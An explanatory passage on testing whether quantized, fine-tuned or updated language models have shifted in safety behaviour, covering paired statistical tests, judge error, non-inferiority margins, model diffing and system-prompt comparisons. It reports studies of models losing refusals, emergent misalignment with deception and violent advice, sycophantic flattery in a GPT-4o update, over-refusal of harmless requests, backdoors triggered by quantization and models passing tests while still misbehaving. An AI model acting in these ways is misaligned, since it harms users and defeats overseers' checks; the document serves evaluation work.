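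The test is much more sensitive when both models get the same prompts. Some prompts are easier to refuse than others, but this affects both models alike, so it mostly cancels out when their responses are compared prompt by prompt. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two models that each answer half the questions correctly and disagree on 10% of them. A tester who ignored the pairing would overestimate the uncertainty in the difference between their scores by a factor of about 2.2, and would need about five times as many prompts to compensate.

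The test assumes that only the difference in weights matters, so Kaya ran the 8-bit copy on the same 400 prompts as a null comparison. Its shift was −1.3 points, with a 95% interval from −3.8 to +1.0. The 4-bit copy's interval, from −14.0 to −6.2, was entirely below that range.

The 4-bit copy complied with fewer harmful requests, but it had not become better at recognising harm. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style (15.2%, compared with 9.5% for the original), though this comparison was exploratory. It refused ordinary harmless requests about as often as the original did. Kübler and colleagues recommend a one-sided version of McNemar's test, which detects only losses. A tester who checked only for increased compliance would have passed this copy and missed the change in its behaviour.

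### How many prompts a test needs

If there is no real shift, the measured shift still varies by chance, with a standard error of √(churn / *N*). To find a real shift 80% of the time, while raising a false alarm 5% of the time, the tester needs it to be about 2.8 standard errors in size. Rearranging the power formula that Kübler and colleagues give leads to

*N* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × churn / shift² ≈ 7.85 × churn / shift².

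| Churn | Prompts to find a 1-point shift | 2 points | 3 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7,800 | 2,000 | 870 | 310 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 3,900 | 1,700 | 630 |

Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many prompts. With 400 prompts and the churn of Llama-3.2-3B's 4-bit copy, the smallest shift a tester could detect 80% of the time is about 5.7 points. Kaya's free-reply test could therefore easily miss a 3-point shift, which would still mean many harmful replies from a model with millions of users.

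Finding no significant difference between two models also doesn't show that they behave alike. Kaya called two models equivalent only if the whole 90% interval for the shift lay within 5 points of zero. Llama-3.2-3B met this standard in the test with the replies already begun, where its interval ran from −3.0 to +3.0.

A tester can reduce the number of prompts needed in two ways. The first is to remove prompts whose results are unlikely to change, which Kübler and colleagues recommend because prompts that both models always refuse never contribute to *b* or *c*. Kübler and colleagues cut one set of exam questions almost in half while keeping most of the questions whose results changed. The shift on the remaining prompts is larger than on the full set, so the tester can't report it as the change in the overall rate. The second way is to reduce the churn. When Kaya ran Llama-3.2-3B at a temperature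 of 0.7, two runs of the original disagreed on 18.9% of prompts, nearly as many as the original and the 4-bit copy did (19.4%). Setting the temperature to zero removes that noise, but most people don't run chat models that way.

### A shift in the other direction

Kaya's two tests give this picture of the 4-bit copies, in which a plus sign means more compliance:

| Model | Reply already begun (562 prompts) | Free reply (400 prompts) |
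|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | **+6.2 points** | −2.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 points | **−10.3 points** |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.6 points | +3.8 points |

Only the two shifts in bold were statistically significant after Kaya corrected for the number of tests. Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful text on 18.0% of prompts before quantization and 24.2% after, with 68 labels changing to harmful and 33 changing from harmful. A tester who pooled the three models in the first column would have found no significant shift, and one who tested only free replies would have missed the increase in harm.

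Comparing many models and settings also makes it easy to mistake a chance difference for a real shift. On a first set of 200 prompts, Qwen3-4B's 4-bit copy complied 10 points more often than the original, with a split of 24 to 4 that looks conclusive by itself. On the 400 new prompts, the difference was 3.8 points and no longer significant. Llama-3.2-3B's shift also shrank, from −14.5 points, but remained significant. Kaya had written down the test and the expected direction before running the new prompts, so this result is much more convincing than the first one.

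### Is it the rounding, or any change of that size?

Llama-3.2-3B may become more cautious whenever its weights are disturbed, whether by quantization or by something else. To test this, Kaya varied the errors that quantization introduces. The 4-bit copy replaces each weight matrix *W* with *W* + *E*, where *E* is the rounding error. He built copies with the error reversed (*W* − *E*), halved and doubled. In three more copies he shuffled the errors within each group of 64 weights, and in another three he replaced them with random noise of the same size.

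| Error added to the original | Qwen2.5-3B, reply already begun | Llama-3.2-3B, free reply |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the rounding error | +10.7 points | −17.8 points |
| The rounding error | +4.8 points | −10.7 points |
| Half the rounding error | +2.7 points | −5.8 points |
| The rounding error reversed | −3.0 points | +3.7 points |
| Average of the six shuffled and random errors | +0.4 points | −1.1 points |

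The shift grows steadily with the rounding error and changes sign when the error does. If only the size of the disturbance mattered, the last two rows would look like the second. Neither reversed copy differs significantly from the original, but each clearly differs from the copy with the real error. The evidence is less clear for Llama-3.2-3B. Its three shuffled copies averaged −4.8 points, almost half the real shift, while the three with random noise averaged +2.5. Six copies give only a rough idea of what an arbitrary disturbance does.

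A tester can therefore infer little about the effect on refusals from the number of bits. The default 4-bit format shifted Qwen2.5-3B's refusals, but another format, MXFP4, did not, even though it damaged the model's general predictions more. For Llama-3.2-3B, MXFP4 caused the larger shift, −16.0 points. Neither model shifted significantly in Q4_K_M, a popular format for the program llama.cpp. Q4_K_M uses more bits, 5 per weight, but that alone doesn't explain the result, because another format with 5 bits per weight did shift Qwen2.5-3B.

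General quality checks are no more reliable. Perplexity, a common one, measures how well a model predicts ordinary text. A copy of Llama-3.2-3B with half the rounding error predicted text almost exactly as well as the original but was already 5.8 points less compliant, so a perplexity check would probably have missed the change.

### How far to trust the judge

Kaya could not read thousands of replies himself, so most of his results depend on the judge. To check the judge, he labelled 800 replies from the first test without knowing which model had produced them. His labels matched the judge's on 78% of replies for Qwen2.5-3B, 81% for Llama-3.2-3B and 90% for Qwen3-4B. For Qwen2.5-3B, the judge labelled 21.1% of replies harmful, while Kaya labelled 38.3% harmful.

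Much of the disagreement was about replies cut off at the 128-token limit. Many of these began with something like a refusal and then started to comply. The judge tended to count a reply only if it contained the harmful content itself, while Kaya also counted one that had clearly begun to deliver it, and either rule is reasonable.

A judge's mistakes can be harmless to a comparison, but they usually make a shift look smaller. Suppose that it catches a share *s* of the harmful replies and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, and that both shares are the same for the two models. Then

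measured shift = (*s* − *f*) × real shift.

In Kaya's figures for Qwen2.5-3B, *s* is about a half and *f* is about 4%, so the judge would report a little under half of the real shift. His own labels do show a larger shift than the judge's, +19.4 points compared with +6.2. But the formula fails if quantization changes how the model writes. For example, if a 4-bit copy rambles longer before complying, a judge that misses truncated replies will miss a larger share of the copy's harmful replies than of the original's.

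The 19.4-point figure is also much less certain than it looks. Kaya labelled all 101 pairs of replies that the judge had rated differently, but only 50 of the 461 it had rated the same. Among the 101, he found harm only in the 4-bit copy's reply 34 times and only in the original's nine times, which accounts for 4.4 points. The other 15 points are extrapolated from the sample of 50. Each of the 25 sampled pairs that the judge rated harmless stands for nearly 16 prompts, so changing Kaya's verdict on one reply could move the total by almost 3 points. The 95% interval runs from +6.0 to +33.4, and Kaya was the only labeller. His labels are good evidence that the shift is real and in the direction the judge reported, but not that it is three times as large as the judge reported.

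The judge was also a 4-bit model. Shewale and colleagues found that rounding a smaller judge from the same family to 4 bits changed 6.4% of its decisions, with almost no effect on its accuracy. Rounding the judge adds noise to the labels, so the comparison requires more prompts.

Some researchers try to do without a judge. In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) examine a model's internal state after it has read a prompt and before it writes anything. They count the words related to danger among those the model is closest to using, then calculate how often a dangerous prompt produces a higher count than a harmless one that sounds alarming. A score of 0.5 means the count separates the two no better than chance. The method is fast and needs no reply, so cut-off text is not a problem. But a model can comply with a prompt even when its internal state registers danger,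 so a tester still has to look at what it writes. Kaya likewise tracked an internal signal that normally controls refusal. The rounding error moved it in the expected direction in both models, but so did errors that left the models' behaviour unchanged.

### Good quality and missing refusals

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, looked for quantized copies that would pass an ordinary quality check despite refusing harmful requests much less often. He tested 51 combinations of model and format, covering six models with up to 7 billion weights. Six combinations served as references, and he compared each of the other 45 with its reference on answer quality and the rate of refusing harmful requests. He labelled a copy a "hidden danger" if its quality had fallen by no more than 2 points and its refusal rate by at least 10 points.

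Nine copies met this definition, with refusals down by 12 to 68 points. These are some of them:

| Model | Format | Change in quality score | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 points | −68.2 points |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 points | −55.5 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 points | −22.7 points |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 points | −12.3 points |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 points | −13.6 points |

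AWQ and GPTQ, 4-bit methods that use sample text to decide how to round the weights, produced seven of the nine. A developer who tested safety only if quality had dropped would have released all nine. Quality did not consistently predict refusals. Kadadekar compared every quality measure with every safety measure, and in each of the 36 pairs, the two measures rose and fell together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others.

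He used fixed cutoffs without a McNemar test for each copy, which hardly matters for a fall of 68 points. The 8-bit copies work as a rough null comparison, since the refusal rate measured by the judge changed by at most 2.6 points in any of them. The cases near the cutoff are less secure. By the judge's labels, no model's refusal rate changed by more than 8.2 points in Q3_K_S, so the last row of the table would not qualify on those labels. Counting refusals by searching for typical phrases can give very different results from using a judge, and the two methods differed by 65 points for one copy of Mistral 7B.

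A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 replies. It agreed with the first judge on 89.9% of them, and its labels did not change the verdict on any of the nine copies. But nobody checked either judge against human labels, and two language models can make the same mistakes, just as two compilers can.

Kadadekar also proposes a screening index to decide which copies need a full safety test. It measures how much a copy's refusals have changed in form, using four features:

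- the share that begin with the most common opening
- the number of different openings, relative to the number of refusals
- how evenly the refusals are spread over those openings
- their average length

In the dangerous copies, refusals tended to become longer and more varied. The index scales each change to between 0 and 1 and takes a weighted average, giving more weight to features that track the loss of refusals more closely. With a cutoff of 0.10, it put 23 of the 45 copies in the low-risk group. That group included none of the nine dangerous copies, and it also excluded another copy that narrowly missed the definition of dangerous.

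This perfect score is limited evidence of the index's accuracy, because Kadadekar chose the features, weights and cutoff using the same 45 copies. He recalculated the weights 45 times, leaving out one copy each time, and the result held, but he kept the same features and cutoff. Even if the 45 were a fair sample of future copies, ten successes out of ten would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as 72%. One feature, the variety of openings, caught nine of the ten by itself. He recommends recalibrating the index before using it on other models or prompts. The index also saves less work than a quality check would, because the tester must first collect each copy's refusals, which is most of the work of the safety test.

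### Why the audits disagree

Other audits are more reassuring. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, collected about 322,000 replies from nine models. In seven of the models, four-bit quantization lowered the attack success rate or left it unchanged. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, where the rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, tested 66 quantized copies of four models and found that quantization can weaken safety and that no method was consistently best.

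Kaya's experiments suggest that such disagreements arise partly because each copy has its own rounding error. Two audits may therefore be testing different things even when the model and the format have the same names. Kadadekar's GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 3B refused 20.9 points less often than the original, while Kaya's complied with harmful prompts 5.2 points less often. They made these copies with different software, but they also used different prompts and judges, so rounding error may not explain the whole difference.

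The prompts could explain much of it. Kaya's two tests gave different results for the same copy of the model, depending on who wrote the start of the reply. Prompts that a model always or never refuses can't reveal a small shift.

Sampling can also change the results. At the highest temperature Prasad and Pal tried, up to 53% of a model's decisions were unstable, although the average success rate of attacks changed only modestly. *Q-resafe* (2025) describes a case in which lowering the temperature from 0.9 to 0.7 got past a model's refusal. An audit that samples one reply per prompt mixes this variation with the effects of quantization.

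In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou quantized the KV cache, which stores intermediate results that a model reuses while writing a reply, rather than the weights. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%. The number of bits at which refusals collapsed varied widely between model families, so no single setting was safe for all of them.

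Audits also count different things. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) reports that *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) found that 3-bit quantization turned 6% to 21% of previously unbiased answers into stereotyped ones. This range covers changes in only one direction. Churn alone produces some changes in both directions, so a tester needs to know how many answers changed the other way before concluding that the model became more biased.

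Ferrara's own results depended heavily on the task and the judge. A Qwen model with 27 billion weights refused 98% of directly harmful requests in every quantized version, even with barely more than one bit per weight. But in open-ended answers, the versions from 4 bits down to one produced stereotypes about a quarter of the time, according to an independent judge. Without a score for the original, these figures do not show that quantization was responsible. Rates from a smaller judge, in the same family as the tested model, were far lower but nearly doubled between 4 bits and one, from 4.2% to 7.8%, while the independent judge's rates were roughly flat (23.8%, 26.7% and 26.6%). Because the trend appears with only one of the judges, Ferrara treats it as provisional.

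He also found that format names can be misleading. The "2-bit" version of this Qwen model used 2.8 bits per weight, and the "2-bit" version of a Gemma model used 2.2, because each kept some parts at higher precision. An audit that groups copies by name therefore mixes different amounts of compression.

Kaya and Kadadekar agree on some formats. Neither saw a large change in refusals at 8 bits, and Q4_K_M also did well in both studies. In all six of Kadadekar's models, Q4_K_M changed the refusal rate measured by the judge by less than 3 points, though he rejected one of the six after his other checks. These results are a reason to try such formats first, but each quantized copy needs its own comparison. This is especially true of files from strangers, since someone can build a model that misbehaves only after quantization.

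## How can a fine-tuned or new model be compared when change is intended?

A change in a quantized copy's behaviour is a side effect, but people fine-tune a model to make it behave differently. If a hospital fine-tunes a model to write discharge letters, nearly every letter should differ from what the original would have written, and a tester who treated each difference as a possible fault would learn nothing. The same problem arises with a new release meant to improve on the last one.

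The original model can still serve as a reference in two ways. The tester can compare only the properties that should not get worse, such as how often the model helps with harmful requests, and decide in advance how much decline to accept. Or the tester can search for unintended differences and then work out which ones matter.

### Showing that a model is not much worse

Drug trials often have to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an existing one. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) also applies this idea to side effects, under the name "non-inferior safety". Researchers choose a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss they will accept, before they see any results. The new treatment passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference is on the acceptable side of the margin.

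For a fine-tuned model, let *d* be the shift in harmful replies relative to the original, so that a positive number is worse, and let Δ be the margin. The model passes if

*d* + 1.96 × standard error < Δ.

When both models get the same prompts, the standard error is about √(churn / *N*), as it was for quantized copies. Suppose that the margin is 2 points and the tester uses 1,000 prompts. On 45 of them only the fine-tuned model gives a harmful reply, and on 35 only the original does:

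```text
shift          = (45 - 35) / 1,000  = +1.0 point
churn          = (45 + 35) / 1,000  = 8%
standard error = sqrt(0.08 / 1,000) = 0.9 points
95% interval   = -0.8 to +2.8 points
```

The model fails the non-inferiority test because the interval extends past 2 points. The interval also contains zero, so a tester looking for a significant difference would find none and might conclude that the fine-tuning did no harm. With 4,000 prompts and the same rates, the interval would run from +0.1 to +1.9. The model would then pass, even though it is significantly worse than the original, because the loss is smaller than the tester had agreed to accept.

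*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), which also uses a margin of 2 points, has a separate verdict for results like the first one, "no difference detected". Testing more prompts can settle such cases. At 8% churn, the tester needs about 1,600 prompts to have an 80% chance of passing a model that is really no worse. If the model is really 1 point worse, only 1 point of the margin is left, and the tester needs about 6,300.

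Many release checks block a model only if they detect harm. In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) show that such checks can often release a worse model when the test is noisy. In their example, the new model's true score is 20 points lower than the old one's, the tolerated loss is 5 points, and the standard error is 10. Such a check releases this model about 56% of the time, compared with about 0.08% for a non-inferiority test, which requires evidence that the loss is within the tolerated limit.

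The rule of releasing a model unless tests detect harm becomes less reliable as testers check more properties, because they usually demand stronger evidence from each check to limit false alarms, which makes real harm harder to detect. In a simulation with 32 groups of test cases, one of them slightly beyond its limit, this rule released the model 99.7% of the time, while the non-inferiority test released it 2.6% of the time. The non-inferiority test needs no correction for the number of groups, because the model has to pass on every one of them.

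The comparison needs a correction if the developer tests many candidate models on the same prompts and releases any that passes. With 100 harmful candidates, Zhang and colleagues found that at least one passed in 97.5% of simulations, compared with 3.0% when they divided the allowed error among the candidates. But the procedure was so strict that in their digit-recognition experiments it kept the old model every time, even when the new one was better on average, because there was too little data to show that nothing had got worse.

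No formula gives the right margin. In an earlier guideline, the European Medicines Agency asks researchers to justify it case by case. Margins in medicine can be wide. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) cites a trial of shorter and lower-dose antibiotic treatment for children with pneumonia that allowed a margin of 8 percentage points. The measured difference was +0.1, with a 90% interval from −3.8 to +3.9. For harmful replies, a margin of 8 points would be very lax, because a model whose rate more than doubled, from 6% to 13%, could pass if tested on enough prompts.

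A subtler danger is a test that can't detect differences. The European Medicines Agency warns that such a trial makes two treatments look more alike than they are. This does little damage when researchers are trying to prove that a drug is better, but here it helps the new model pass. If the harmful prompts are so blunt that both models refuse every one, the shift is zero, the interval is tiny and the new model passes whatever margin was chosen. Some drug trials include a placebo group to show that they can detect a difference. For the same reason, a tester of language models could include a copy of the model with deliberately weakened refusals.

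### What ordinary fine-tuning does to refusals

These precautions matter because fine-tuning often weakens refusals even when the training examples are harmless. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained three models on code, summaries in German and science questions, one task after another, in all six possible orders. They measured how often each model complied with 240 harmful requests.

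| Model | Before | After, average | After, range over the six orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.1% | 68.7% | 57.9% to 76.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.8% | 33.5% | 19.6% to 52.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.1% | 8.5% | 5.8% to 15.4% |

Every order made every model worse, but by very different amounts. When science questions came first in Llama's training, they raised its rate only to 10.4%, while the orders that ended with science questions left it at 47.7% on average. So a tester could not predict the effect of all three tasks by checking each one separately. The developer has to repeat the comparison after every round of training, preferably against the original model, because several small losses, each within the margin, can add up to a large one.

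Llama's refusal rate on harmless requests that merely sound dangerous also fell, from 72.4% to 12.3%, which most users would welcome. The opposite problem appeared when Ruellan and Benavides-Prado mixed examples of good refusals and harmless compliance into the training. Mistral then complied with only 1.0% of harmful requests, averaged over three orders, but refused 66.4% of the harmless ones, up from 13.0% before any fine-tuning. Its scores on the three tasks barely differed between the methods, so a test of the new skill would have revealed neither problem. A comparison therefore needs separate margins for refusals of harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones.

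Refusals may fade so easily because models learn many of them as stock phrases. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, found that half of Llama-3-8B's replies to harmful requests opened with "I cannot provide information". A model learned a fixed refusal about as quickly as an unrelated fixed sentence, which suggests that it was learning the wording rather than a reason to refuse. Replies tailored to each request lasted better, but still not well. After further ordinary training, the rate of harmful replies rose from 24% to 87% in a Mistral model that had learned fixed refusals, and from 11% to 70% in one that had learned tailored replies.

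Results for published fine-tuned models are less alarming. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) compared 213 published fine-tuned versions of two models with their originals on 1,523 safety prompts in 13 categories. Their test results imply that about 44% to 65% of the shifts, depending on the models and topics, counted as largely unchanged.

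Researchers hoped that a fine-tuned model could report its own shift, which would take much less work than testing it. Without special training, versions of Qwen3-14B named the right direction (safer, riskier or unchanged) only 12.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing. An add-on trained for the purpose reached 72.6%, but always answering "unchanged" would have scored 64.6%. For versions of Gemma on unfamiliar topics, the add-on scored 51.9%, against 51.0% for always answering "unchanged".

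### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also cause broad misbehaviour. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code, and it then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. They called this emergent misalignment and published the result in *Nature* in January 2026.

Training on good code can also make a model slightly worse, so a copy trained on secure code is a better reference than the original model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) compared each model trained on insecure code with such a copy. The models completed 240 sentences, such as one about being betrayed by someone they trusted, and a judge scored the completions from 0 to 10. The effect of insecure code appeared again in GPT-4o. Among 12 open models, only two showed it in both of their training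 runs, and these were the only two instruction-trained models with more than 200 billion weights. Three others showed it in one of two runs.

This count depends partly on how sensitive the test was. In one run, Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.99 points worse than its secure copy and Qwen3-235B scored 1.02 points worse, but only Qwen's difference was statistically significant. Llama counts as inconsistent, although the two effects were almost the same size.

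Misbehaviour tended to appear late in training, after the model had mostly learned to write insecure code. In five of the seven affected runs, Schreiber and Goldstein could have stopped training with at least 90% of the skill learned and no significant loss of good behaviour. This is promising, but the rule counts a failure to detect harm as a pass. In the run they plot, the difference stayed close to zero until the stopping point, so that result looks sound. For the others, a non-inferiority test would be more convincing.

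Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured the effect more broadly in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and scored eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and discrimination. They left out prompts on the same subject as the training data, because a model trained on bad medical advice will give more of it. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers. The controls hardly changed, which suggests the bad answers caused the effect.

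Some behaviours were already common before training and had little room to grow, so they measured each shift as a share of that room:

shift = (new rate − old rate) / (1 − old rate)

A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model now misbehaves every time. The average shift across all behaviours and datasets ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Both extremes need some caution. Ministral also lost 6.7 points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may be mistakes. The training method may have reached only part of Qwen3.8-27B, which has an unusual design. The results also come from only one training run per combination.

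Most earlier studies used a single rate from a few questions, often the eight that Betley and colleagues selected. Domingues and colleagues found that this rate is a good guide to the overall size of the effect but a poor one to how the effect is spread across behaviours. In 68% of pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, the shift in at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. Models trained on a dataset of incorrect mathematics scored zero on the eight questions, yet their average shift in deception was 0.31.

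Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible, while Domingues and colleagues saw no clear pattern with size, though none of their models had more than 70 billion weights. Their models fine-tuned on insecure code alone also scored zero on the original questions, which is consistent with the other study. Fine-tuning on other datasets, such as sycophantic replies, had much broader effects.

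As of late 2026, emergent misalignment is a real effect, but it varies enormously with the model and the training data, and many combinations barely show it. Passing a test after an attempted fix doesn't prove that the misalignment is gone. Dubiński and colleagues, whose work Domingues and colleagues cite, found that after some fixes, models pass standard tests but still misbehave in certain contexts.

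### Searching for differences nobody predicted

A non-inferiority test covers only the properties that somebody thought to measure. Model diffing looks for the rest by comparing two models and describing how they differ. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested a version that needs only the models' replies:

1. Give both models the same 1,000 prompts, taken from real conversations with chatbots.
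2. Have a language model describe how the two replies to each prompt differ.
3. Group similar descriptions, and have a language model summarise each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A uses more tables".
4. Decide which model the hypothesis is about from the majority of the descriptions in the group.
5. Check the hypothesis on 500 new prompts, where a judge decides whether it fits model A's reply better, model B's, or neither.

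The last step measures frequency and accuracy. Frequency is the share of new prompts on which the judge detects the difference. Accuracy is the share of those prompts on which the judge picks the predicted model. Hypotheses with high accuracy but low frequency may matter most for safety.

This happened with a Qwen model that was made misaligned by training it on risky financial advice, using other researchers' methods. The hypothesis that it gives harmful or unethical advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%, or about 17 of the 500 prompts. If both models gave such advice equally often, all 17 would point to the fine-tuned model only about once in 131,000 tries. An average score over all 500 replies could easily hide these cases. The method also detected that the fine-tuned model's replies were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

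Kempf and colleagues then compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found changes that Google had not documented. The newer preview put tables in 13.9% of its replies, up from 0.7%, and used more mathematical notation. These differences are real but aren't faults, so someone still has to go through the list and decide which ones matter, as a tester does when comparing JavaScript engines.

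The method failed on a Gemma model trained to assume that its user is a woman. It reported shorter and poorer replies, which were side effects of the training, but missed the assumption itself. The researchers found that the model had never expressed the assumption in its replies to the test prompts, few of which made the user's gender relevant. No method that uses only the replies could have found the assumption from those prompts, though prompts about topics such as clothes or family might have revealed it. Rare faults are also easy to miss. If a fault appears on one prompt in 10,000, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of missing it.

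A tester with more access can compare more than the models' replies. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible next token. These probabilities can shift without changing the token the model outputs, so they can reveal the effects of fine-tuning even on unrelated text. Other methods compare the models' internal activity, but they can also raise false alarms. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, explains that fine-tuning can make an existing concept look new by changing how the model represents it. The review treats such findings as hypotheses that need testing.

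### Models with planted traits

Kempf and colleagues knew that their method had missed a trait only because other researchers had trained it into the model. Nobody has a list of the differences to expect in an ordinary model, so when a method reports nothing, there may be no differences or the method may have missed them. Researchers can use models with planted traits to measure a method's sensitivity, much as they can use planted faults to test a comparison of compilers. The method found one of the two planted traits here, but two traits are far too few to estimate a detection rate.

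*AuditBench* (2026) uses models with hidden behaviours to compare auditing techniques. Its developers had a language model rewrite replies to remove even indirect hints of the planted behaviour, because a carelessly planted behaviour can be too easy to find. For example, a tester might investigate the Qwen model only because its replies had become seven times shorter, and then come across the harmful advice.

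The changes that fine-tuning causes by accident may be weaker than traits researchers plant on purpose, or spread over many topics, so planted traits are only a rough guide to them. Most earlier work on self-reports had asked models about planted behaviour. Because of this limitation, Yoshida and colleagues tested published models.

### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI finished the rollout on April 25, changed the system prompt two days later, and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

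OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the update. OpenAI had compared it with the existing model using offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, and an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new model and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Both looked good on the whole. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the evaluation and A/B test results and launched it.

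OpenAI had a reference and compared the two models, but none of the evaluations it used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. They did not track how often the model agreed with users when it should not have. Similarly, a Csmith checksum cannot reveal a wrong value that never reaches a global variable.

The A/B test may even have favored the worse model, because it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, and people often like being agreed with. The update had also used these ratings as a new training signal, so a flaw in them could affect both the training and the test of its result, much like a common-mode failure. OpenAI thinks the problem came from a combination of several changes that had each looked good separately.

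OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good. The new tests should catch the same fault next time. For faults that nobody has named yet, the most useful warning is the kind of unease the testers felt, and model diffing might turn such impressions into something that can be checked. To detect sycophancy, it would still need prompts that give the model an opportunity to flatter someone.

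### Comparing a release with its predecessor

OpenAI also admitted that it had disclosed too little about the update in its release notes. This is common. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine providers and found that only two point out safety-relevant changes in their release notes. None of the seven that also run a chatbot disclose which dated model version it uses.

Customers may therefore have to detect changes for themselves. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart. The model's name was the same, but the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A customer needs saved replies from the old version to make such a comparison, since the provider may no longer offer that version. A null comparison, between two runs of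 the same version, is also useful because it measures how much answers vary when the model hasn't changed. In an earlier study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, answers from the same version differed on 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions.

For major releases, developers usually publish a system card, which describes the model and its safety tests. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, compares that model with two earlier ones, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. The new model scored between the two on tests of safety in coding and computer use, and had the best result so far on an outside test of resistance to hidden malicious instructions. In the assessment of general behaviour, it was roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 and slightly behind Mythos Preview. In its announcement, Anthropic described the model's level of misaligned behaviour, such as deception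 and helping users to do harm, as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8.

Showing non-inferiority requires a margin chosen in advance and a confidence interval that rules out a decline larger than that margin, so "roughly comparable" is not enough. A better score also doesn't always mean a lower risk. In its April 2026 card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the model its best aligned so far but thought it probably posed the greatest alignment risk, because a more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves.

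The June card also shows why an overall comparison is not enough. The new model generally behaved about as well as its predecessor, but some of its replies in conversations about suicide and self-harm were worse. Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its chat website, and planned to address it when training later models. Software that uses the model without that prompt would not benefit from the change.

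## Can differently prompted copies of one model check each other?

Anthropic's fix for the conversations about self-harm changed the system prompt but not the model's weights. Because a model's behavior depends on its prompt, a tester can give it the same request under two system prompts and compare whether it helps or refuses, without needing a second model. But the tester has to know whether the two prompts should lead to the same outcome.

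### Which changes should make no difference?

Rewording a request, changing its layout, translating it or adding an irrelevant role shouldn't affect whether the model helps. But a change of context can be a good reason to help more or less, such as when a user says she is a nurse, or when an operator (a business that builds a product on the model) permits frank discussion of drugs.

| Change | First version | Second version |
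|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "I'm a nurse. At what dose does this medicine become dangerous?" | "As a nurse, I need to know the dose above which this medicine is dangerous." |
| Context | The first question, with a system prompt for an assistant to intensive-care teams | The first question, with a system prompt to treat every user as an anonymous member of the public |

If the model answers one wording in the first row and refuses the other, at least one outcome is wrong. In the second row, a difference means nothing until somebody has written down what should happen. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, covers almost exactly this case:

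| System prompt | Intended response to the nurse |
|---|---|
| None | Probably answer, perhaps with a caution about doses |
| Assistant to intensive-care teams | Be more willing to answer |
| General assistant | Lean towards answering, perhaps with a note on safety and mental health |
| Coding assistant | Hesitate, and suggest better sources |
| Treat users as anonymous members of the public | Probably decline |

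Under this rule, identical behaviour can be a fault. A model that answers as freely under the last prompt as under the second has not followed its operator's instructions. The rule uses words like "probably", so a single reply can't break it, and the tester has to compare how often the model answers under each prompt over many requests.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* separates defaults, which users and developers can change, from hard rules, which they cannot. This makes some tests simpler. If a hard rule forbids helping with a request, no developer's system prompt should make the model help, so changing that prompt counts as a neutral change.

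### Metamorphic relations

Software testers call a rule that links the outputs of related inputs a metamorphic relation. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as an implication, which for two inputs is

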